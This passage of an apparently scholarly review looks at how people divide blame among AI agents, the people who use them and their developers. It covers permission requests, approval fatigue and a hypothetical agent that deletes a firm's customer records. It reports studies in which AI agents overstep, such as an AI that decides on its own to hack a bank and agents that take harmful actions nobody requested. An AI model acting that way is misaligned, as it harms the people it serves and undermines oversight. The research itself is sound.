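In a second study, 194 people read the same stories about a warning system without AI. They did not assign this system more responsibility when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an assistant only when it is an AI. The ratings of the assistant support this better than the ratings of the driver do. The driver's responsibility ratings also fell by 17 points when the system without AI was active. The main statistical test did not rule out chance, but the published margin of error excludes zero, so a warning of any kind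 might take a little responsibility off the driver.

Even with the AI active, participants held the driver 68 points more responsible for the crash than the AI. When the driver avoided a crash, participants held the driver and the AI about equally responsible. So an agent that only proposes cancellations might get a large share of the credit for a lower bill but a smaller share of the blame for the lost records.

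The software-bill agent does more than advise, because it carries out the cancellation once the owner agrees. It also chooses which services to propose, so the owner may never consider the others. Both are reasons to expect people to blame it more than they would a vibrating steering wheel.

### How responsible approvers feel

People who oversee machines can also judge their own responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten short flight videos. Each time the drone got into difficulty, the video stopped, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The AI always left the correct action available until the last video, in which the drone crashed whatever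 the participant chose.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. A second option was enough to increase how responsible they felt, and the groups with two, four and six options did not differ reliably. Faas and colleagues conclude that the number of options did not affect how responsible people held the AI or its developer, but their own tests found that the groups with one and six options differed in how responsible they held the AI.

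A permission request closely resembles the one-option condition, since the user can only accept or refuse the proposal. But refusing did not help a drone in trouble, and participants rejected all the actions in under 2% of their decisions. By contrast, an owner who refuses to let an agent cancel a service keeps the service and pays for another month. Approvers may therefore feel responsible when refusing would have prevented the harm, and much less responsible when the agent presents its plan as the only way to do the job.

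In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) separated the immediate feeling of causing something from the judgment people make when they think about it. They measured the feeling using people's tendency to underestimate the delay between a deliberate action and the event it causes. In the second of two experiments, 50 people pressed a key, a computer said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way to gain or lose points. Participants chose the direction when they used the arrow keys, but the computer chose it at random when they pressed the space bar.

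Participants judged the delay before the computer spoke to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected for its length. They judged the delay between the computer's word and the ghost's movement to be about 31 milliseconds longer than expected, and choosing the direction made no difference. Didion and colleagues infer that people felt they had caused the computer's action but not its outcome. Because the researchers adjusted the estimates for the length of each delay, the evidence that people felt this less for the outcome is stronger than the evidence that they didn't feel it at all.

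The answers were different when the researchers asked participants directly whether they had caused the ghost's movement. Participants mostly said yes when they had chosen its direction and no when they had pressed the space bar. Approving the cancellation of a named service is closer to choosing the direction, so an owner who looks back on it will probably accept having caused the loss, though they may not have felt that they were deleting anything when they clicked. The parallel with the space bar is weaker, because an agent told to "cut the software bill" does not choose at random.

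Help from a machine can make people feel less in control even while they are still steering. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm with a joystick while software blended their commands with its own. As the software's share increased, performance improved but participants felt less in control. Similarly, a user whose agent usually proposes the right action may get better results but feel less involved in them.

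### How people answer permission requests

Most of the detailed evidence about permission requests comes from programming, where agents ask before they run commands or change files. The practice is already becoming less common. Claude Code used to ask by default, but since 14 August 2026 new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on what users did with the requests:

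| Behaviour in Claude Code | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a request to take a single action | 3% of requests |
| Rejecting a plan that the agent presents for approval | 39% of plans |
| Starting with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Having ever switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% of users |

Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. People reject plans much more often, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

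Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published these results to support its decision to replace manual approval with the automated check. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

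Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that relied on manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, harmful actions the user never asked for can get through manual approval, and an observer who treated every approval as a sign of what the user wanted would misjudge those cases.

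Programmers' own accounts are more flattering but support the same conclusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

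Three-quarters of them looked more carefully at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% were less likely to allow a deletion. This caution should help the owner in the software-bill story, provided the request makes clear that cancelling the service means deleting data. Some requests don't make their consequences clear. One practitioner described approving an action, only for the agent to do something they didn't expect.

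Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped less overreach than either other method. The people who wrote them had set most of them to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them while the agent was running. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

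People can still miss defects even when they have time to inspect an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

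More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden defects. Beginners resolved about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they didn't (5.8 minutes).

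Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues studied the review of finished code, which gives people more time and more to look at than a request to run a command. People who miss a defect when reviewing finished code are unlikely to do better when approving a command in a pop-up.

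### What approval does to blame

Philosophers usually hold someone accountable only if the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. *Owning Decisions* applies these conditions to people who make decisions with the help of AI. A good permission request can satisfy both conditions, because the owner learns what the agent is about to do and can refuse in time to prevent harm.

Approval also changes what the owner intends. When they give only one instruction, they intend a lower bill and may not be thinking of any particular service. Once they approve a cancellation, they intend that too. If they knew it would delete the records, they also knowingly accepted the loss, even if they regretted it. Although the idea came from the agent, the owner is then in a similar position to a user who orders the harmful act outright. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed such a user much more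 than the AI that carried out the order.

Asking permission gives the owner both knowledge and a choice, but an agent could provide one without the other. It could announce each cancellation in advance without letting the owner refuse, or let the owner refuse without explaining what would be lost. Researchers could compare these versions to find out how knowledge and choice each affect blame. If people blamed an owner who was fully informed but couldn't refuse as little as one who knew nothing, then approval would add to the owner's blame mainly by giving them a choice.

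Frequent requests mainly reduce the owner's knowledge of what they are approving. The owner can still refuse the nineteenth cancellation, but they may no longer be reading the requests. How far this excuses them depends on how many requests they received and how much time they had. A programmer who faces hundreds of requests a day cannot study each one and still get any work done. The owner in the example has about thirty services and could read every request in perhaps half an hour, so the number of requests is a poor excuse.

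An unclear request is a better excuse, because reading it carefully would not have helped. "Cancel unused service?" does not mention the customer records. Some of the blame then moves to whatever made the request misleading, such as an agent that never checked what the service contained or a developer who designed the request to show only the price. The owner might still be at fault for approving it without asking what "unused" meant, but that is a much milder criticism than saying they knowingly destroyed the records.

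A request can also be accurate and complete but too technical for the user to understand. Suppose it reads "terminate tenant, zero-day retention". An IT administrator would understand that the provider will delete the firm's data immediately, but the owner of a twelve-person firm might not, and so couldn't tell from the request whether to approve it. Unlike someone who receives a misleading request, the owner may know that they don't understand it, and could refuse or ask for an explanation. If they approve it anyway, observers might reasonably blame them for risking other people's data.

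### An informed approval and a routine one

The two approvals below lead to the same cancellation and the same loss.

| | Informed approval | Routine approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the request contains | The name of the service, and a warning that the provider will delete 2,000 customer records | "Cancel unused service? (19 of 24)" |
| What the owner knows | The records will go | A service that the agent calls unused will end |
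| What the owner could do instead | Refuse, or save the records first | Refuse, but without any apparent reason to |
| What the owner intends | The cancellation, accepting the loss | Only the cancellation |
| Strongest excuse | A mistaken belief that the firm had a copy | Nothing in the request pointed to the records |
| Strongest criticism | The owner knew and went ahead | The owner was responsible for the records and did not check |

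After the informed approval, there is little to blame the agent for, because it found the problem, reported it and waited. Some people might think it should have refused or offered to save the records, especially if they expect an agent to protect its user from mistakes. After the routine approval, the path model would predict some blame for both the agent and the owner, because the agent labelled the service "unused" without checking what it held and the owner relied on that label.

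Observers may not draw this distinction as sharply as they should. The research on cars suggests that they expect a human supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes, even if this is hard. They may also overestimate how carefully people read permission requests. Someone who has never answered a few dozen in a row could easily assume that an owner who approved a request had considered it.

In a third, harder case, the request includes the full warning about the records, but it is the nineteenth of 24, and the owner clicks "approve" without taking it in. The owner did not knowingly accept the loss, but ignoring the warning was careless. The agent's log would be identical to the one from the informed approval, so an investigator with only the log could establish what the owner had the opportunity to know, but not whether they knew it. A dozen approvals within a few seconds of each other would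 still suggest that the owner had not read the requests.

The wording of the request also affects how the owner sees what happened. An owner who understood what they were approving can remember deciding, but one who clicked through the list may remember only that the agent cancelled some services. That owner could sincerely tell a customer that the agent had lost the data, even though the customer would see the owner's approval in the log.

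### Asking less often

In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if that made them slower. The question concerned serious decisions, so we can't infer much from it about how many requests people would tolerate for trivial ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

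Removing the requests altogether also has drawbacks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent that continues without input at each step gives its user fewer chances to intervene before its actions take effect. Errors can also spread, because the agent may base later steps on an unnoticed mistake.

An agent could instead ask only when the answer matters. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines when a shopping agent should buy something without checking first. The decision depends not only on whether the user would like the product, but also on how much warrant the agent has for buying it, whether the purchase is reversible, how much it costs and how urgent it is. Current models often went ahead when people would have wanted them to ask. Adding a check for warrant made this less common, with far fewer interruptions than confirming every purchase. People also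 differed on when the agent should ask, and a few examples of a person's own choices predicted that person's view better than any choice of model or prompt that the researchers tested.

Reversibility is an especially useful test in the software-bill story, because the firm can restart most cancelled subscriptions the next day but cannot recover the deleted records. An agent that asked only about steps it couldn't undo would cancel the harmless services on its own and ask one question, about the service with the customer data. The owner would be more likely to read that question than the nineteenth in a series, and would have less excuse for approving it without thinking.

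This arrangement resembles the "approver" role in the scale of user roles, and it depends on the agent recognising which decisions are serious. If the agent can see only the billing page, the service with the customer records looks like any other unused subscription. The agent will cancel it without asking, and the owner will have no more chance to stop it than in the one-instruction version.

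## How do people judge the developer's control?

In the software-bill story, the developer, not the owner, decided that the agent could see only the billing page. The developer may have made that decision a year before the firm installed the agent, so people who ask who was in control on the night of the loss may never think of it.

An owner's instruction comes shortly before the harm, and anyone with the log can read it. A developer chooses the training, tools and testing much earlier, and outsiders usually learn about those choices only if somebody investigates. The choices also apply to every copy of the agent. It is reasonable to ask what the owner did wrong when one firm loses its records, but when four hundred firms lose theirs in the same way, a design fault is a better explanation than carelessness by every owner.

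Saying that a developer programmed an agent to do something makes the agent look less autonomous, and so less blameworthy. It can also make the developer look more blameworthy, because the developer could have built the agent differently or tested it first. But a person could excuse the agent as a mere program and also excuse the developer, if they think nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

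### Ignoring a test and failing to run one

Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their bank-hacking story in Study 4, which had 159 participants in its final sample. In one version, Henry Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. The developer's security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, Brown asks only for money and the AI decides to hack the bank. This developer had not done enough security testing, and experts thought it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests.

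| Average rating (0 to 100) | User orders the hack, developer ignored a test result | User asks only for money, developer tested too little |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the user | 88 | 36 |
| Blame for the AI | 49 | 68 |
| Blame for the developer | 78 | 82 |
| Causal contribution of the user | 86 | 38 |
| Causal contribution of the AI | 54 | 73 |
| Causal contribution of the developer | 78 | 82 |
| Foreseeability for the user | 71 | 25 |
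| Foreseeability for the AI | 53 | 61 |
| Foreseeability for the developer | 81 | 62 |

When Brown had asked only for money, people blamed the developer more than anyone else, including the AI that broke into the accounts, even though the developer took no part in the hack. When Brown had ordered the hack, they blamed the developer only about ten points less than they blamed him.

Participants thought the hack was much more foreseeable to the developer with the test result than to the one that had tested too little, but they blamed the two about equally. The path model can explain this, because a developer that fails in its obligation to test has a poor excuse for its ignorance. But the versions also differ in what Brown did, and his criminal order might have drawn some blame away from the developer that knew about the danger. If so, the ratings could be about equal even if people think that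 ignoring a test result is worse than not running the test.

Oddly, participants rated the hack as more foreseeable to the developer (81) than to Brown, who ordered it (71). Carro and Lagnado suggest that Brown might not have known whether his order would work, while people expect a developer to know what its system can do. They add that participants may have had general foresight in mind. The developer could predict that somebody would use the AI against a bank, but not that Brown would use it against this one.

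Another set of ratings suggests that people do take account of how many users an AI has. Participants estimated how likely the hack would have been without each party. In Study 2, which had no developer, they rated the likelihood without Brown at about 24 out of 100 when he ordered the hack and 41 when he asked only for money. In Study 4, which included a developer, the figures were 59 and 57. Carro and Lagnado did not ask why, but both stories describe an AI that millions of people use. Once participants knew that the developer had released it without dealing with the danger, they may have assumed that another user would eventually have set off a similar hack.

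### What happens to the other ratings

Comparing Study 4 with Study 2 also suggests how a developer's presence affects blame for Brown and the AI. When Brown asked only for money, his blame was 50 without the developer in the story and 36 with it. The AI's blame was 74 without the developer and 68 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Brown ordered the hack, his blame was about 87 in both studies. A careless developer seems to reduce blame for a user who meant no harm, but not for one who asked for a crime.

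Carro and Lagnado conclude that bringing in another human changes only how people judge the other humans, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Brown's blame fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5, and they found no significant difference between the two falls. The fall in Brown's blame was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). The two studies also had different participants, and those in Study 4 were almost nine years older on average.

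The stories differ in other details too. In the Study 4 version where Brown asks only for money, he goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised, although the developer expects users to watch it continuously. If this affected his blame, it should have increased it. The developer's presence may have reduced his blame by more than the 13 points observed.

Carro and Lagnado also propose that the developer makes the AI's behaviour seem more constrained. If so, people should have blamed the AI noticeably less once they knew about the developer, but there is little sign that they did.

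### Unfair decisions and harmful outcomes

People may blame developers and users for different things. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with a total of 1,153 Americans, separate from the 2021 research on supervised AIs. Participants read about an AI that made a decision about a person, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user (an organisation) deserved.

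In Study 1, a technology firm's AI rejects Taylor's job application. Depending on the version, it gives no reason, says she lacks experience, or says it rejected her because she is a woman. In Studies 2 and 3, a hospital's AI classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient. Taylor waits eight hours and then either gets a prescription or dies. The AI again gives no reason, an acceptable reason, or a discriminatory one. In Study 3, the discriminatory reason could be about race instead of gender.

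An acceptable reason did not reliably change anyone's blame compared with no reason. The table gives the effects of a discriminatory reason and of Taylor's death.

| Change in average blame (points) | AI | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory reason instead of none, Study 1 | −0.07 | +1.74 | +1.16 |
| Discriminatory reason instead of none, Study 2 | +0.10 | +0.70 | +0.32 |
| Discriminatory reason instead of none, Study 3 | +0.13 | +1.00 | +0.28 |
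| Death instead of a prescription, Study 2 | +0.60 | +0.47 | +0.76 |
| Death instead of a prescription, Study 3 | +0.80 | +0.45 | +0.82 |

Unfairness increased blame for the developer most, while a death increased blame for the hospital more than for the developer. Lima and colleagues think this may be because the developer controls how the system explains its decisions, and the hospital controls whether to use the system and so how much harm it can do. By this reasoning, people would blame the developer of the software-bill agent for a foolish way of choosing services, such as one based only on the last login, and blame the owner for using the agent where a mistake would do serious harm.

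This is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure how much control people thought the hospital had. A simpler explanation for the hospital's extra blame is that it left Taylor, a sick patient, in a waiting room for eight hours, when a nurse could have checked on Taylor regardless of the AI's classification.

The AI got hardly any extra blame for discriminating, perhaps because people don't think a machine can be prejudiced. Lima and colleagues conclude that harm also had little effect on blame for the AI. In Study 3, though, Taylor's death raised blame for the AI by almost as many points as it raised blame for the hospital. The effect size for the AI is smaller mainly because participants disagreed more about how much to blame it.

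### "It was programmed to"

That disagreement seems to depend partly on what people think programming implies. Participants explained their ratings of the AI in their own words, and the researchers sorted 993 of these explanations into overlapping categories. They estimated how each category was related to blame, adjusting for the story version and the other categories.

| What the explanation mentioned | Number of people | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
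|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's programming or its developer's role | 443 | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| The AI's own part in the decision | 417 | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 (not statistically significant) |
| The idea that machines cannot be blamed | 174 | −1.36 | −0.29 (not statistically significant) | +0.02 (not statistically significant) |
| The user's role or the need for oversight | 194 | +0.10 (not statistically significant) | −0.36 | +0.45 |

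People who mentioned programming blamed the AI about a point less and the developer half a point more. One wrote that the system "was just acting based on how it was programmed". People who thought that machines cannot be blamed also blamed the AI less, but they did not blame the developer more.

The explanations and the version of the story together accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3% for the version alone. Lima and colleagues infer that people's attitudes to blaming machines matter more than anything the AI did. But participants were justifying a rating they had just given, and an explanation that repeats the rating is bound to predict it. Somebody who has given the AI a zero is likely to write that software can't be blamed, and some of the explanations in the second row amounted to "the system is to blame".

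On average, participants who mentioned programming blamed the developer more. This link with the developer's rating is more informative because the participants were explaining their judgment of the AI, so they could have mentioned programming without blaming the developer more.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people how far chatbots have control over, and responsibility for, what they do. Answers averaged only 2.53 on a seven-point scale. About 39% explained their answer by saying that chatbots are just programmed code, and about 31% said that humans are in control. One of them wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." The researchers counted the two explanations separately, and people who call a chatbot "just code" are not necessarily blaming anyone. People might also answer differently about an agent that works alone overnight, since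 the question was about chatbots.

Developers train the model behind an AI agent on data and then add instructions and limits. The result can surprise them, so "programmed" is misleading if it suggests that they wrote a rule for every decision. Training is still a form of developer control, and all current agents have gone through it. Carro and Lagnado's participants nevertheless blamed the AI far more when it had chosen the hack itself. If they had thought that training ruled out autonomy completely, they would have excused the AI to the same degree whether or not it made that choice. Most people probably treat programming as a limit on autonomy that varies in degree. Whether it should excuse an AI is a philosophical question.

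### An attempt to make the AI seem more autonomous

If people excuse an AI because they think it follows its programming, learning that it does not follow fixed rules should make them blame it more. Lima and colleagues tested this in Study 3. Some of the 538 participants read, in two extra sentences, that the hospital's AI had learned from past decisions about patients and that its developers had set no explicit rules. The others read nothing about how it worked. Everyone later answered three questions about the developer's control, such as whether the decision "was explicitly programmed by its developer".

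The extra sentences had no significant effect on blame for the AI, the developer or the hospital. They also hardly changed the answers about control. Judging from the published statistics, the difference was about 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of roughly 0.2. Lima and colleagues describe the manipulation as unsuccessful and left it out of their main analysis, although it did have a very small but detectable effect on perceived autonomy (*p* = 0.01).

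With such a small change in perceived autonomy, the study had little chance of finding a change in blame. Suppose that every extra point of perceived autonomy added a full point of blame for the AI, which would be a remarkably strong link. The extra sentences would then have raised blame by 0.32 points. The standard deviation of the blame ratings was about 2.1, so the effect size would have been:

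0.32 / 2.1 ≈ 0.15

A study with 538 participants would detect an effect of that size less than half the time. If each point of autonomy added only half a point of blame, it would detect the effect about one time in seven. The null result is therefore very weak evidence that autonomy doesn't matter, and Lima and colleagues don't interpret it that way. They suggest instead that people's beliefs about programming may be hard to change.

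That may be true, but two sentences are a weak test of it. They described how the AI had learned, but the AI then did exactly the job the hospital had given it, with no sign of independence. The phrase "learned from past decisions" could also suggest that the AI was copying the hospital's staff. And some people in the comparison group may have assumed that an AI learns from data without being told. The answers about control also shifted by 0.47 points when people were given a discriminatory reason rather than no reason, although that reason gave no information about how the developer had built the system.

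A stronger manipulation would vary how the decision itself was made. Some participants could read that the developer had written the rule that sent Taylor to the waiting room, and others that the system had worked out its own way of ranking patients, which its developer had neither designed nor expected. Carro and Lagnado's wording was closer to this, since their AI "took the initiative" in choosing the hack, and it produced a much larger difference in blame. The drawback is that a developer who did not expect something also seems less able to have foreseen it.

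### Who chose the car's settings

The developer usually has control in advance, but a user can have some too, for example by choosing how a self-driving car should act in an emergency. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, McManus and Rutchick (2019) described a fatal crash and varied whether a person was driving an ordinary car or had bought a self-driving one, and whether the manufacturer or the owner had programmed the self-driving car. These differences affected how responsible participants held the buyer. McManus and Rutchick take this as evidence that people care about who made the choice and whether someone actively did something.

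In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) report a series of studies comparing harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed drivers more than people who used an autonomous car. They blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human was less involved in the harm or did not know about the programming that led to it.

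McManus and colleagues got this result both when participants divided a fixed total of blame and when they rated each party separately, so the fixed total alone does not explain the manufacturer's extra blame.

These results suggest that people care about control over the agent before the harm, as long as they know who had it. If the owner in the software-bill story had switched off a setting that protects services with stored data, people would probably blame the owner more and the developer less. If the developer had shipped the agent with that protection off and the owner had never seen the setting, people would probably blame the developer more. A log of the agent's actions that night would not show who had turned the protection off.

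A car's level of automation does not fully determine whom people blame for a crash. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) reports that people blame the manufacturer when a fully autonomous car hits a pedestrian. Results for partly automated cars conflict. Participants in the TU Delft experiment mainly blamed the driver, but *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study in which people tended to blame the automation and its manufacturer. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4% of the student participants blamed the driver even when the car was fully automated. They could also have blamed the manufacturer or the programmer, whom most studies combine into one party.

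### Varying both kinds of control

No published experiment appears to vary developer control and user control separately. Carro and Lagnado's Study 4 comes close, but the developer's conduct changes together with Brown's request and his supervision of the AI. They leave the question of which type of control matters most to future research. The experiments in *Not in Control, but Liable* compare the owner of a fully automated car with passengers in driverless and ordinary taxis. None of these people controls the vehicle, so the comparison is about their role.

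The missing experiment could use the software-bill story. In all four versions below, the agent cancels the same service because nobody has opened it for 90 days, and the firm loses the same records.

| | Owner approves each cancellation | Agent cancels without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer wrote the 90-day rule | Both have control | Only the developer has control |
| Agent worked out the 90-day rule itself | Only the owner has control | Neither has much control |

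Participants would rate the agent, the owner and the developer separately. If people assign blame according to control, the developer should get more blame when it wrote the rule, and the owner should get more blame when they approved the cancellation.

The agent's ratings would answer a harder question, which is whether one controlling human is enough to make an agent seem like a tool. Suppose that people give the agent 70 points of blame when neither human has much control and 40 when both do. These figures are invented. If each human's control removes an equal share of the agent's blame, the two remaining versions should each get 55. If one human is enough, they should each get 40. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether the owner's approval makes less difference when the developer wrote the rule:

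Equal shares: (70 − 55) − (55 − 40) = 0

One human is enough: (70 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 30

This calculation compares differences, so it needs more participants than a comparison of two versions. If ratings are as spread out as Carro and Lagnado's, about 50 people per version would probably be enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but detecting a gap of 10 would take around 340.

The developer and the owner would each have to know the same things in every version. A developer who writes a rule can better foresee its effects, and an owner who approves a cancellation knows that it is about to happen. Every version could therefore include the facts that the developer had never tested the agent on services with stored data, and that the owner knew which service would be cancelled but not what it held. The owner in the right-hand column might learn which service it is from an automatic notice that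 arrives too late to stop the cancellation.

The researchers should also check that participants noticed who was in control, because Lima and colleagues' two sentences had so little effect. They could ask participants who decided on the 90-day rule and whether the owner could have refused it. A small pilot study would show whether the wording works before they recruit 1,400 people.

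## Does blaming the AI reduce blame for the people around it?

Suppose a customer whose records the firm lost blames the agent a good deal. The customer might then place less blame on the owner who installed it and the developer who built it, or might blame them just as much. Stuart and Kneer describe the worry that people who blame an AI may let off the owners, users and designers who should answer for it. *Hiding Behind Machines* considers both that danger and the opposite one, that human operators will become scapegoats when technology fails.

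### A fixed amount or separate judgments

People might divide a fixed amount of blame for each harm among everyone involved, so blaming the agent more would mean blaming someone else less. Or they might judge each party separately, by what it did, knew and could have prevented. The path model suggests separate judgments, because its questions about obligation and capacity apply to one party at a time. For example, the owner has the same duty to check what a service holds even though the agent should have checked too.

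The way researchers ask about blame can favour one answer. Some ask participants to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, so the humans' combined share must fall whenever the AI's share rises, whatever participants think of the humans. Others ask participants to rate each party on a separate scale, so all the ratings can rise together.

Suppose a participant rates the blame of the owner and the developer at 60 out of 100 each, and the agent's at 0. The participant then learns something that makes the agent look worse and raises its rating to 30, leaving the other two unchanged. The owner's share of the total blame falls from 50% to 40%, although the participant blames the owner as much as before.

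Separate scales can also mislead. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which reports experiments on blame for authorities and their subordinates, notes that asking participants about both parties may prompt them to compare the two. People who rate only one party might blame it more because they have nobody else to blame.

Carro and Lagnado measured blame for each party on a separate scale, and their results don't look like a fixed amount of blame being divided up. When Brown asked only for money, the average blame for him and the AI added up to 124 points. With a careless developer in the story, the total for all three was 186, so most of the developer's blame was not taken from Brown or the AI. Carro and Lagnado contrast the developer's high ratings with the idea of a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous AI does.

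### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked whether people blame humans less when they see more of a mind in an AI. In Study 1, 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents. In one, photo software tagged a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average they gave the AI about 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%.

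On average, participants who rated the AI's mind one point higher on a seven-point scale assigned 3.8 percentage points more of the blame to the AI and 3.0 fewer to the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not reliably change. This is a correlation, because Joo did not manipulate how much of a mind the AI seemed to have.

In an experiment (Study 3), 101 participants read about a video service whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. Some also read that the AI was called Tony, could "make intentional decisions" and liked playing the guitar. They assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to the AI and 23.2% to the company, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% in the other group. The programmer's share, if anything, rose slightly. Joo suggests that people easily lose sight of a company because its workings are complex and opaque, while a programmer is too close to the AI to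 claim that it acted independently.

The evidence for both differences is weaker than it looks. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give *p*-values of about 0.09.

In Study 2, 163 participants rated each party on a separate seven-point scale. This time the AI with a personality was Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. The table shows the average ratings and converts them to percentage shares. Each party's share is its rating minus 1, because the scale starts at 1, divided by the sum of these adjusted ratings for all four parties.

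| Party | Rating, AI without a personality | Rating, AI with a personality | Implied share without | Implied share with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

Only the AI's rating rose significantly. The ratings of the programmer, the company and the government also rose slightly, but each one's share of the total would have fallen. A researcher who had only the shares might conclude that Tay's personality had reduced the blame placed on the humans.

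The arithmetic can't explain everything, because it lowers the company's share by only 0.6 points here, compared with about six points in Study 3. But Study 3 was small and used a different story. Joo advises caution because the apparent scapegoating depended on how participants had to answer.

### Evidence for and against a trade-off

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that when a human and a machine act independently of each other, blame for one reduces blame for the other. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and war. In Studies 1 and 2, participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that kept to it, whether the agent was a human or a machine. The trade-off in blame appeared in Study 3, again regardless of which agent was the machine.

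This trade-off works in both directions. An agent that ignored its instructions would make the firm's owner look better, and a reckless owner would make the agent look better. For this pattern to be good evidence that blame shifts, participants must have rated the agent and the owner separately. If they divided a fixed total of blame, giving more to one would automatically leave less for the other. Even with separate ratings, the cause could be comparison, just as a slightly careless driver seems almost blameless beside one who ran a red light.

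In other studies, blame for the humans did not fall. Dawtry and Callan's participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, and they blamed a safety manager and a military officer about as much when the robot seemed more autonomous as when it seemed less so. Individual participants also did not seem to be dividing a fixed amount of blame, which would have led those who blamed the military robot more to blame the humans less. Blame for the robot had a correlation of only −0.16 with blame for the officer, and almost exactly zero with blame for the operator. Blame for the officer and blame for the operator had a correlation of 0.63, so participants who blamed one human more tended to blame the other more too.

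These correlations might hide a modest trade-off, because some people are harsher than others and give everyone high ratings, which would push the correlations up. Harshness is unlikely to hide a strictly fixed total amount of blame, though, because if the total were fixed, a harsh person would have no more blame to give than a lenient one.

Blame can also move between humans. In Lima and colleagues' study of supervised and autonomous AIs, participants held the supervisor less responsible when the AI was completely autonomous, but held everyone else associated with it more responsible. This makes sense if people judge each party by its part in the harm, since a supervisor has less to do with an autonomous system, while the others have let a machine work without supervision.

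People can also assign less responsibility to one party without assigning more to another. In a study by Faas and colleagues, drone overseers who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

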